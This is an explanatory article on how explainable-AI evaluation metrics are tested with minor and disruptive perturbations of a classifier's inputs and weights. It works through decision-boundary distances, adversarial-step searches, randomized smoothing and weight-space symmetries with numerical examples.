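# Minor and disruptive perturbations: using a classifier's decision boundary to test explanation methods

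## What are minor and disruptive perturbations?

A minor perturbation is a deliberate change to a classifier's input, or to the classifier itself, that leaves the predicted class unchanged, while a disruptive perturbation is one that changes it. The terms come from explainable AI, the field that builds and tests methods for explaining a model's predictions. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) defined them in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* to test the scores researchers use to grade these methods. Because there is no known correct explanation to compare against, they sort perturbations by their effect on the prediction, which can be observed, and then examine how the explanations and their scores change.

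### Classifiers and decision boundaries

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns one of a fixed number of classes. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which compute a score for every class and predict the class with the highest score. In symbols, $f(x;\theta)=\hat{y}$, where $x$ is a list of $D$ numbers (such as the pixel values of an image), $\hat{y}$ is one of the classes $1,\dots,C$, and $\theta$ is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit the examples. Input space is the set of all possible inputs, and parameter space is the set of all possible weight settings. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes.

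Suppose a bank uses a classifier with two features, an applicant's income $a$ in tens of thousands and the number of years $b$ in their current job. The classifier gives these features weights of 2 and 1, and the bank grants the loan if $2a+b$ exceeds 10. The decision boundary is the straight line $2a+b=10$. An applicant who earns 40,000 and has been in the job for three years scores $2\times 4+3=11$ and gets the loan. A neural network for images has thousands of input features, so nobody can draw its decision boundary, and even measuring how far an input lies from it is difficult.

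### Attribution and evaluation metrics

Explanation methods come in many kinds, but the tests discussed here mostly concern attribution. Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, define an attribution as a vector with one entry per input feature, where each entry is the importance of that feature to the prediction. For images, researchers usually display the vector as a heatmap. Three methods come up again and again:

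- The gradient is the slope of the class score with respect to each feature: how fast the score would change if that feature alone moved slightly.
- Input times gradient multiplies each slope by the feature's own value.
- Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along a straight path from a neutral baseline input (a black image, for instance) to the real one, and multiplies each average by the feature's distance from the baseline.

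For the bank's applicant, the gradient is $(2,1)$ and input times gradient is $(8,3)$. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros also gives $(8,3)$, because the slopes of a plain sum are the same everywhere. Attribution methods can therefore differ even on a simple sum. Both answers are correct because they measure different things: $(2,1)$ is the effect of one more unit of each feature, and $(8,3)$ is each feature's share of the total of 11.

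An evaluation metric is a function that takes an explanation and returns a quality score. Hedström and colleagues call it a "quality estimator" and write it $\Psi(\Phi,x,f,\hat{y})=\hat{q}$, where $\Phi$ is the explanation method and $\hat{q}$ is the score. Among the common types described in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), faithfulness metrics measure how much covering up features degrades the model's output, and localisation metrics compare the heatmap with a box or mask drawn around the object. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) found 362 relevant publications and sorted their metrics into 41 groups.

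The metrics often disagree. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) separates a property, such as faithfulness, from the metrics that measure it, and warns that several metrics for one property can lead to different conclusions. Hedström and colleagues, for example, trained a network on handwritten digits pasted onto small photographs, explained its predictions with three methods, and graded the explanations with two faithfulness metrics. The gradient method ranked first on one metric and last on the other.

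### Why nobody can check an explanation directly

Settling such a dispute would require comparing each explanation with the correct one. This is routine for predictions because test sets come with labels, but there are no such labels for explanations of a neural network, and asking people to write them does not help. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) explains that if humans understood the model, they would not need the explanation. People can judge plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to them. This differs from faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation matches what the model computes. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that when a heatmap looks odd, the viewer cannot tell whether the explanation method has failed or the model itself is flawed.

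In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show that a model can work very differently from how people expect. They trained a language model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text, and it reached 65.7% accuracy. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model kept its original answer on 64.0% of the samples, usually with little loss of confidence. A human annotator would surely mark the words of the question as essential, so an attribution that scored them near zero would look absurd, but it might well be faithful to the model.

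One way around the problem is to build data for which the answer is known. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth": the features that determine the label in the data, and the features that influence the model's prediction. Only the second matters for faithfulness, because a model may rely on a spurious correlation, and a faithful explanation should then show it. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes a dataset of circles, squares and triangles laid over busy *Where's Waldo?* pictures. The background doesn't help distinguish the shapes, so it is reasonable to assume, though not proven, that the model relies on the shape. Hedström and colleagues object that even in toy datasets the supplied explanation may not match the model's decision process, and that only perfect knowledge of the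 model would provide a true explanation.

Their own solution starts by separating the parts of the evaluation process that can be checked from those that cannot. In an evaluation, a model makes a prediction for an input, an explanation method produces an attribution for that prediction, and a metric turns the attribution into a score. They count the inputs and models as checkable, since one can read off the models' predictions and compare them with labels, and the explanations and their scores as uncheckable. Any uncertainty about an explanation carries over to its score. They call this the Challenge of Unverifiability.

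So nobody can establish a metric's validity (whether it measures what it claims to measure) by comparing its scores with correct answers. We can still test its reliability by holding the explanation method and the metric fixed, changing something whose effect we can check, and seeing whether the scores respond sensibly. This is why Hedström and colleagues perturb only the input and the weights. One could also alter the explanation itself, and earlier researchers had proposed that a metric should score a random explanation differently from a real one. But that test has no independent measure of how much damage the alteration did, whereas the predicted class provides one when the input or weights change.

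### The two definitions

A perturbation, in general, is a function $\mathcal{P}$ that sends a point of some space to a different point of the same space. Write $\mathcal{P}_X$ for a change to the input and $\mathcal{P}_F$ for a change to the weights. Let $\hat{y}=f(x;\theta)$ be the original prediction and $y'$ the prediction afterwards. There are three cases:

$$y'=f(\mathcal{P}_X(x);\theta),\qquad y'=f(x;\mathcal{P}_F(\theta)),\qquad y'=f(\mathcal{P}_X(x);\mathcal{P}_F(\theta)).$$

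In the first only the input changes, in the second only the weights, and in the third both. Stripped of some notation, the definitions of Hedström and colleagues then read, for a tolerance $\epsilon$ much smaller than 1:

$$\text{Definition 1 (minor):}\quad \|\hat{y}-y'\|_p\le\epsilon$$

$$\text{Definition 2 (disruptive):}\quad \|\hat{y}-y'\|_p>\epsilon$$

The double bars denote a distance between the two predictions. For classification, the authors take $p=1$, the sum of absolute differences, and the conditions reduce to whether the predicted class stays the same. This is because the classes are numbered with whole numbers, and two different whole numbers are at least 1 apart, which is always more than $\epsilon$. If a classifier can assign several labels to one input, such as "dog" and "car" to the same photograph, the predictions are strings of zeros and ones, and changing a single entry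 makes the perturbation disruptive. For regression, where the output is a quantity such as a price, the authors leave the choice of $\epsilon$ to future work.

Neither definition uses the true label. If a classifier mistakes a wolf for a dog and still does so after the input is changed, the change is a minor perturbation. A change that corrects the mistake is disruptive, and so is one that causes a mistake.

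The bank example illustrates all three cases. Changing the input moves the point while the boundary stays fixed. If the applicant's income falls from 40,000 to 34,000, the score falls to $2\times 3.4+3=9.8$, so the bank refuses the loan and the perturbation is disruptive. Changing the weights moves the boundary instead. If the weight on income falls from 2 to 1.7, the same applicant with an income of 40,000 also scores 9.8 and is refused. In the joint case, both change. If the weight falls to 1.7 and the income rises to 50,000, the score is $1.7\times 5+3=11.5$. The bank grants the loan, so the combined perturbation is minor, although the change in weight alone would have been disruptive. Hedström and colleagues define the joint case but did not run tests on it.

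"Minor" describes a perturbation's effect on the predicted class, not the size of the change. Multiplying the applicant's income by ten raises the score from 11 to 83, but the bank still grants the loan, so this perturbation is minor, whereas the cut of 6,000 was disruptive. In an experiment by Ju and colleagues, deleting the entire question was a minor perturbation for 64.0% of the samples. Adversarial attacks are disruptive because they make the model predict the wrong class, even though they change an image too slightly for people to notice. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that one could construct a strong minor perturbation or a weak disruptive one, though they see no practical use in doing so. Their experiments use weak noise for the minor case and strong noise for the disruptive one, which makes it easy to mistake the terms for their everyday meanings.

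Other researchers make much the same distinction, often without these names. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) adopts the terms and the test to assess a new way of scoring explanations. *CoLaX* (2026), on explanations for time series, reports stability tests with added noise, time shifts and amplitude changes, and keeps only the perturbed inputs that preserve the predicted label. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), on detecting intrusions in networks of connected devices, uses a stricter protocol that requires similar confidence as well as the same class.

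The usual condition for changes to the model is looser. Mishra and colleagues survey tests that require the altered model to have predictive performance similar to the original's. Unlike Definition 1, which applies to a single input, this condition applies to performance across many inputs. A retrained loan model can be as accurate as its predecessor and still reject an applicant whom the old model accepted, which makes the retraining disruptive for that applicant.

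### Four possible outcomes

After a perturbation the class has either stayed or changed, and so has the explanation. Whether a class has changed is plain. Two attributions, on the other hand, are almost never identical to the last digit, so someone has to decide how much difference counts. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SAFARI*, suggest a rule of thumb for the case where one compares two heatmaps by their correlation: above 0.6 the explanations are consistent, below 0.4 they are inconsistent, and in between one cannot clearly decide. With that grey strip in mind, the outcomes are these:

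| | Explanation stays about the same | Explanation changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Class stays the same** (minor perturbation) | Expected: same decision, same reasons | Apparent failure: the explanation looks unstable |
| **Class changes** (disruptive perturbation) | Apparent failure: the explanation looks insensitive | Expected: new decision, new reasons |

The expectations in the table rest on the assumption that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If so, explanations for similar inputs should be similar when the model's decisions are similar and differ when they are not. Jacovi and Goldberg found this assumption in many earlier tests. They state it explicitly but leave the debate over its merits to later work. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already argued for half of it in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), where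 they called it crucial that similar inputs should not lead to substantially different explanations. Huang and colleagues call both apparent failures "misinterpretations" and search for them only among inputs within a fixed small distance of the original, a limit that Definitions 1 and 2 do not include.

The best-known demonstrations concern the top-right cell. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered images too slightly for the eye to notice. The network gave each altered image the same label as the original, but the heatmaps were very different. Many readers took this as proof that the explanation methods were unreliable.

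Ju and colleagues dispute that inference. A long calculation ends in one of only a few classes, so an unchanged class is little evidence that the calculation stayed the same. With two classes, they note, even completely random reasoning would reproduce the original prediction half the time. The network may have reached the same answer for the slightly altered input by a different calculation, in which case a faithful explanation should change. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree whose first branch tests whether a certain feature is above or below 3. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, go into different halves of the tree, where the model is likely to use quite different features. The correct explanations then differ too, even if the final class is the same. Before blaming the explanation method, one would have to show that the model's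 computation stayed the same. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) therefore calls for metrics that separate the weaknesses of attribution methods from those of the network.

The bottom-left cell is no easier to interpret. When the applicant's income fell to 34,000, the bank's decision flipped, but the gradient of the score stayed at $(2,1)$ and input times gradient went only from $(8,3)$ to $(6.8,3)$. (Explaining the score for refusal instead reverses the signs but keeps the order of importance.) These attributions describe the bank's sum exactly on both sides of the decision boundary. The decision changed because the total fell below 10. The weight on income stayed the same, so an explanation that changed drastically would have been unfaithful.

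An unchanged explanation is harder to excuse when the model's learned weights have been destroyed. In the classic experiment, from 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network with a randomly initialised copy of the same architecture and checked whether the heatmaps changed. Mishra and colleagues report that some methods always fail this test. These results are contested, though, and Hedström and colleagues cite several independent groups who have since found confounding factors in the test.

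## How far is an input from the decision boundary, and what carries it across?

Whether a change to an input is minor or disruptive depends on the input's distance from the decision boundary and on the direction of the change. For a linear classifier, school geometry gives the distance exactly. Nobody knows how to compute it for a large neural network, so researchers look for limits on it instead. They either search for a short change that alters the class, which shows that the boundary is at least that close, or prove that no change below a certain length can alter the class.

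### The distance for a linear classifier

A two-class linear classifier computes a score $s(x)=w\cdot x+b$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. It predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative, so the decision boundary is the set of inputs with a score of zero.

If the input moves by a step $r$, the score changes by $w\cdot r=\|w\|\,\|r\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the step and $w$, and the double bars denote ordinary (Euclidean) length. The fastest way to lower a positive score is to step directly against $w$, which lowers it by $\|w\|$ per unit of length. The shortest route to a score of zero therefore has length

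$$D(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|},\qquad\text{and the step itself is}\qquad r^*=-\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

For $w=(3,4)$, $b=-1$ and $x=(1,2)$, the score is $3+8-1=10$ and $\|w\|=\sqrt{9+16}=5$, so the distance to the boundary is $10/5=2$. The step $-\tfrac{10}{25}(3,4)=(-1.2,-1.6)$ moves $x$ to $(-0.2,\,0.4)$, where the score is $-0.6+1.6-1=0$. Going slightly further in the same direction changes the class.

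The distance depends on the units of the features. The bank's applicant, with an income of 40,000 and three years in the job, is 0.45 from refusal, and the nearest boundary point is an income of 36,000 with 2.8 years in the job. If the bank records income in thousands instead of tens of thousands and divides the income weight by ten to match, every decision stays the same, but the distance becomes 0.98. The nearest boundary point is then an income about 190 lower, with almost a year less in the job. Pixels all share one scale, so this problem is milder for images. The distance also depends on how we measure length. If length means the largest change to any one coordinate, the distance in the numerical example is $10/7\approx1.43$ instead of 2. All the distances below are Euclidean.

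### Why the size of a change does not settle the matter

Adding a random number between 0 and 1 to each coordinate of $x=(1,2)$ never changes the class. Both weights are positive, so the noise can only raise the score, from 10 to at most $10+3+4=17$. This noise is at most 1.41 long, too short to reach the boundary in any direction. Random numbers between 0 and 100 produce noise up to 141 long, but the class still never changes, because every such step leads away from the boundary. A step along $(4,-3)$, at right angles to $w$, leaves the score at 10 however long it is. A step of length 2.01 directly against $w$ changes the class.

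Noise centred on zero can cross the boundary, but it often fails to. If each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-2$ and 2, only one draw in 24 changes the class. For Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, the probability of a change is

$$P(\text{class changes})=\Phi(-D/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. With a distance of 2, noise with $\sigma=1$ changes the class in 2.3% of draws and noise with $\sigma=2$ in 16%. No value of $\sigma$ gets the figure to 50%, because half of all draws raise the score. So even very strong noise is an unreliable way to produce a disruptive perturbation of a two-class linear classifier.

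The formula also works in reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) points out that a linear model's error rate in Gaussian noise determines the distance from the input to the boundary. For example, an error rate of 1% at $\sigma=0.1$ puts the nearest error about 0.23 away. Most of the paper's image results lie close to the same relationship.

### Random directions in high dimensions

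The more features an input has, the larger random noise must be, relative to a well-chosen step, to change the prediction. If we move from the input along a random direction $v$ in $d$ dimensions, forwards or backwards, a linear classifier changes its prediction after a distance of $D/|\cos\theta|$, where $\theta$ is now the angle between $v$ and $w$. The squared cosines between $v$ and any $d$ mutually perpendicular axes add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages $1/d$. A typical cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, which makes the typical distance of the order of $\sqrt d\,D$.

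In two dimensions that factor is 1.4. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $224\times224\times3=150{,}528$ numbers, so the factor is 388. Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.1$ on such an image has a length of about 39. If a linear classifier's boundary is 0.23 from the image, this noise is roughly 170 times as long as the shortest disruptive step, yet it leaves the class unchanged in 99% of draws.

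*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves a more general result about the shortest step that changes the class when the step must be a combination of $m$ random directions. Setting $m=1$ gives purely random noise, and setting $m=d$, the number of input dimensions, gives the worst case. For linear classifiers, the shortest step is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the worst-case distance $D$. Mostly random noise can therefore still be dangerous. If an adversary can choose any step within a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ drops to 10.

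For a single random direction, with two classes and the theorem's parameter $\delta$ set to 0.05, the proof guarantees, with a probability above 70%, only that the factor lies between $0.31\sqrt d$ and $33\sqrt d$. For the 224-pixel image, this range is 120 to 12,800, so the figure of 388 is best read as an order of magnitude. With 250 or more directions, the theorem's limits are within about 15% of $\sqrt{d/m}$.

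*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the $\sqrt d$ result to uniform and Gaussian noise, provided that the linear classifier's weights point in a random direction. This condition matters for one-sided noise. For example, adding random numbers between 0 and 1 to every pixel brightens the whole image by about 0.5 in every draw. If the classifier's weights line up with brightness, its prediction may change much sooner than $\sqrt d$ suggests, or never, depending on whether brightening moves the image toward the boundary or away from it.

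Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the argument holds only if the boundary stays nearly flat over the distance a random line covers before meeting it. That distance is about $\sqrt d\,D$, because the line runs nearly parallel to the boundary. Over that distance, a boundary that bends like a sphere of radius $\rho$ departs from a flat one by about $(\sqrt d\,D)^2/2\rho$, which is small compared with $D$ only if $\rho$ is much larger than $d\,D$.

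Fawzi and colleagues turn this into an exact condition on the boundary's curvature. At each point on the smooth boundary between two classes, they consider the largest ball that touches the boundary without crossing it, and they measure curvature by the smallest of these balls. For a single random direction, a 224-pixel image and $\delta=0.05$, the condition requires that ball's radius to be over 800 million times the distance to the boundary. They found this curvature too difficult to estimate directly, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which looked almost flat except where the boundaries of different classes met.

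The measurements are more encouraging than the condition. In four image networks, using 1,000 images each, the shortest steps averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length for all values of $m$ from $d$ down to $d/100$. But for a 224×224 color image, $d/100$ is about 1,500 directions, so the results are good evidence that the prediction holds for partly random noise and weaker evidence that it holds for a single random direction.

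In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary around 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures. For each image they searched for the nearest boundary point, then the nearest one at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also tried random mixtures of these directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, which counts against the older idea that class-changing inputs are isolated points or sharp spikes.

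A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so random noise puts on average only 1.6% of its squared length into any given set of 50 perpendicular directions. Random noise therefore usually fails to cross the decision boundary, even though many short perturbations would cross it. This limit does not apply to structured noise. Fawzi and colleagues changed a network's prediction to "pineapple" with an imperceptible pattern built entirely from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016".

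Paiton and colleagues also compared networks with the same architecture but different training. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples, moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. It had a much stronger effect than architecture or accuracy. A noise level that is harmless to one network may therefore be disruptive to another with the same architecture.

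### Several classes

With more than two classes, an input has a boundary with each rival class, and the nearest one sets the distance. If a linear classifier gives class $k$ the score $f_k(x)=w_k\cdot x+b_k$ and predicts class $\hat y$, the distance is

$$D(x)=\min_{k\ne\hat y}\frac{f_{\hat y}(x)-f_k(x)}{\|w_{\hat y}-w_k\|}.$$

The nearest decision boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a score of 10, "wolf" 8 and "car" 5. The weights for dog and wolf differ by a vector of length 1, so the wolf boundary is 2/1 = 2 away. The weights for dog and car differ by a vector of length 5, so the car boundary is only 5/5 = 1 away. A large gap between the top two scores, which people often read as confidence, therefore doesn't prove that the input is far from every boundary.

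### Estimating the distance for a deep network

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies the linear formula repeatedly. The algorithm replaces each class score with its tangent, the linear function that has the same value and slopes at the current input. It then moves the input to the nearest boundary of this linear approximation and repeats until the network's prediction changes. Because these moves often end exactly on the boundary, the algorithm lengthens the total step by 2% to cross it.

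The step DeepFool finds does change the class, so the true distance to the boundary is no greater than that step's length, but the algorithm may have missed a shorter one. For GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, DeepFool's steps averaged 0.19% of the length of the image vector. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step based on the signs of the gradient's components, gave 4.7%. That is about 25 times DeepFool's figure, so relying on it would have greatly overestimated the distance.

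One-step methods such as the fast gradient sign method also fail when the slopes give them little to follow. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that in networks trained long past their best test performance, the slopes become smaller away from the boundary and are often zero in practice. The boundary may therefore be close even if a one-step search finds no class-changing step.

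The current remedy is to run several searches and keep the shortest distance found for each input. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, do this with a large pool of search methods, because different methods, and even different settings of one method, return different distances for the same image. They then choose small combinations that come close to the whole pool's results with a fixed amount of computation. For Euclidean distances, a combination limited to 4,000 passes through the model matched or beat AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, on 12 of 13 models.

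The result is still an upper bound. It also measures something slightly different, because Scionis and colleagues look for the smallest change that makes the prediction differ from the true label. An image that the model already misclassifies is therefore at distance zero, however far it is from a change of predicted class. A search used to sort perturbations into minor and disruptive should instead look for a change in the model's own prediction, as DeepFool does.

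### Proving that the boundary is no closer

A lower bound on the distance requires a limit on how fast the scores can change, called a Lipschitz constant. If the gap between the top score and any rival changes by at most $K$ per unit of length, closing a gap of $M$ takes a step of at least $M/K$. In the linear example, $K=5$ and $M=10$, so the bound is 2, which is also the exact distance. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on the idea, every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a Lipschitz constant, but its value is unknown after ordinary training.

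Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a valid upper bound, but often one too large to be useful. For example, if each of twenty layers can double a difference, the bound is about a million. Researchers therefore build networks whose layers cannot enlarge differences at all. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to ImageNet models with one to two billion parameters. The approach gives guarantees for networks designed this way, but it does not help explain an ordinary network that already exists.

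Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, at the price of replacing it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from a base classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the class that $f$ predicts most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. If the top class has probability $p_A$ under this noise and the runner-up has $p_B$, then $g$ keeps its prediction for every change shorter than

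$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses the function $\Phi$ used above. The proof considers every base classifier that would produce these probabilities and asks which is the easiest to overturn. With two classes, the answer is a linear one whose boundary is at right angles to the change. In the numerical example with $\sigma=1$, the top class has a probability of $\Phi(2)=97.7\%$, so $R=2$, which again is exactly the true distance. No larger radius is provable from the two probabilities alone.

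The guarantee covers $g$, not the base network $f$. Suppose a thin sliver of another class passes very close to an image. Random noise almost never lands in the sliver, so $p_A$ is high and $R$ is large, but a tiny step into it changes the prediction of $f$. The certified radius therefore does not apply when the model being explained is $f$.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computation, because nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image, and *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. The certified radii are also small. In the 2019 results, the smoothed classifiers were correct and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49% of images, and to a radius of 3 on only 12%.

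### Checking the class after adding noise

Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ on a 224×224 RGB image has an $L_2$ norm of about 39, far larger than these radii, so a certificate rarely shows that a noisy test image has kept its class. Running the model once on the noisy image is enough to check this, and the definitions of Hedström and colleagues require nothing more.

The designer has to check each noisy input separately. In the linear example, a designer who draws 100 samples with $\sigma=1$ and calls them all minor will be wrong about two of them on average. Assuming that noise with $\sigma=2$ is strong enough to be disruptive is a much worse mistake, because about 84 of the 100 samples will still have the original class, and an average over all 100 will mostly reflect minor perturbations. It is safer to sort the samples by observed class and report how many fell on each side of the boundary.

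Designers often clip noisy pixel values to the permitted range, which changes the perturbation. The comparison should therefore use the exact image that the model and the explanation method receive.

Noise can move an input much closer to the boundary without changing its class. In the linear example, noise between $-1$ and 1 in each coordinate can lower the score from 10 to 3, which cuts the distance to the boundary from 2 to 0.6. For a linear classifier, recording the scores as well as the class shows when this has happened. For a deep network, a DeepFool-style search from the noisy input gives an upper bound on the remaining distance. Neither check shows whether the noisy image still resembles anything in the training data.

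## What does crossing the boundary mean when the weights change?

Changing the weights moves the decision boundary while the input stays fixed. The perturbation is disruptive if this puts the input on the other side of the boundary.

The linear classifier with weights $w=(3,4)$ and constant $b=-1$ gives the input $x=(1,2)$ a score of 10, and its boundary is the line $3x_1+4x_2=1$. Suppose the weights change to $(1.3,\,0.6)$ and the constant to $-2.7$. The boundary moves to the line $1.3x_1+0.6x_2=2.7$, and the score of $x$ becomes $1.3+1.2-2.7=-0.2$. The class of $x$ changes, so the weight change is disruptive for $x$. The same weight change is minor for the input $(3,3)$, which keeps its class because its score only falls from 20 to 3.

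This matters more for weights than for inputs. A designer can draw new noise for each image, but usually has to use one noisy copy of the network for the whole test set. The same change to the weights will then be minor for some images and disruptive for others.

### How far do the weights have to move?

The score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$ treats weights and features alike. If $x$ stays at $(1,2)$, the score is a linear function of the three numbers $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$, with slopes 1, 2 and 1. The distance formula from input space therefore still works with the roles swapped:

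$$D_\theta(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\sqrt{\|x\|^2+1}}=\frac{10}{\sqrt{1+4+1}}=\frac{10}{\sqrt6}\approx4.08.$$

The 1 under the root comes from the constant $b$. The shortest step is $-\tfrac{10}{6}(1,2,1)$, which takes the weights to about $(1.33,\,0.67)$ and the constant to $-2.67$, where the score is zero. This step is large, since its length is 4.08 and the original weights and constant together have a length of $\sqrt{26}\approx5.1$. The 4.08 is not comparable with the distance of 2 in input space, because one is in units of weights and the other in units of features.

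Which inputs count as close to a change of class can also depend on which distance is used. The input $(101,-73)$ also has a score of 10, so it is 2 away from the boundary in input space, just as $(1,2)$ is. In parameter space it is only $10/\sqrt{15{,}531}\approx0.08$ away, about a fiftieth of the distance for $(1,2)$, because a slight rotation of the line barely shifts it near the origin but shifts it a long way at distant points.

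With several classes, suppose each class has its own weights and constant. Closing the gap between the top score and a rival's then takes a step of length

$$\frac{f_{\hat y}(x)-f_k(x)}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt{\|x\|^2+1}}.$$

The denominator is the same for every rival $k$, so the nearest class in parameter space is always the one with the second-highest score. In the earlier example with scores of 10 for "dog", 8 for "wolf" and 5 for "car", the nearest class in input space was "car", but in parameter space it is "wolf".

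### Multiplying every weight by random noise

In their framework, MetaQuantus, Hedström and colleagues multiply every weight by its own random number, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 1, rather than looking for the shortest step. They give example spreads of 0.001 for minor perturbations and 2.0 for disruptive ones, and note that the right value depends on the model and the task.

Read 2.0 as a standard deviation and apply the noise to the linear example. With random factors $\nu_1,\nu_2,\nu_3$, the new score is

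$$s'=3\nu_1\cdot1+4\nu_2\cdot2-\nu_3=3\nu_1+8\nu_2-\nu_3.$$

The average of $s'$ is $3+8-1=10$, the old score. Its variance is $2^2\times(3^2+8^2+1^2)=4\times74$, so its standard deviation is $2\sqrt{74}\approx17.2$. The class changes when $s'$ falls below zero, which happens with probability $\Phi(-10/17.2)\approx28\%$. So noise at the "disruptive" setting is minor in about 72% of draws. The paper uses the symbol $\Sigma$, which usually stands for a variance. If it does here, the class changes in only 21% of draws. At the "minor" setting of 0.001, zero is over 1,000 standard deviations below the average, and the class never changes in practice.

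For any two-class linear classifier the probability is

$$P(\text{class changes})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|s|}{\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}\right),$$

where the $c_i$ are the terms that add up to the score $s$, here 3, 8 and $-1$. Apart from the constant, these are the input-times-gradient attributions. Multiplicative noise therefore has most effect on a score that rests on a few large terms, or on large terms that nearly cancel. If 100 terms of 0.1 each made up the score of 10, noise with $\sigma=2$ would change the class in fewer than one draw in a million.

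These figures do not carry over to deep networks with many classes, where strong noise passes through many layers and can reduce the network to guessing. With ten equally common classes, guessing would keep the original class for about one input in ten, and with 1,000 classes for about one in 1,000, so most perturbations would be disruptive. But one has to measure whether a given noise level reduces a given network to guessing.

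Hedström and colleagues chose multiplicative noise to maintain the variance of the network. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 does this almost perfectly, but at a standard deviation of 2, the average squared weight grows fivefold and 31% of the weights change sign. Even this noise is gentler than replacing the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, because each weight's expected value stays the same.

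### Large weight changes that leave the function untouched

It is also possible to change the weights a great deal without moving the boundary at all. In a standard network, each hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed activation function. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the argument for a network $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold the weights of the two layers and $\sigma$ now stands for the activation function. Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the hidden units, and replace $W_1$ by $PW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2P^\top$. Because $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately, the reordering passes through it and cancels:

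$$W_2P^\top\sigma(PW_1x)=W_2P^\top P\,\sigma(W_1x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x).$$

A layer with ten hidden units has $10!=3{,}628{,}800$ such orderings, which can lie far apart in parameter space. If the units' weight vectors are roughly equal in length and at right angles to each other, reshuffling all of them moves the layer's weights by about $\sqrt2$ times their norm. A freshly randomised layer with weights of the same size would be about as far away, but would have lost everything the network had learned.

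In networks with the ReLU activation, $\max(0,z)$, a second kind of weight change also leaves the output the same. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so one can multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by that number and divide its outgoing weights by it. According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), this gives one free scaling factor for every hidden unit, but it fails for activations such as the sigmoid and tanh, which do not scale this way.

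Adding one hidden ReLU unit to the linear example shows what follows from this. The unit computes $\max(0,\,3x_1+4x_2)$, and the model multiplies the result by an output weight of 1 and subtracts 1. The input $(1,2)$ again scores $11-1=10$. If the incoming weights change from $(3,4)$ to $(300,400)$ and the output weight changes from 1 to 0.01, the weights move by about 495, but the score stays the same for every input.

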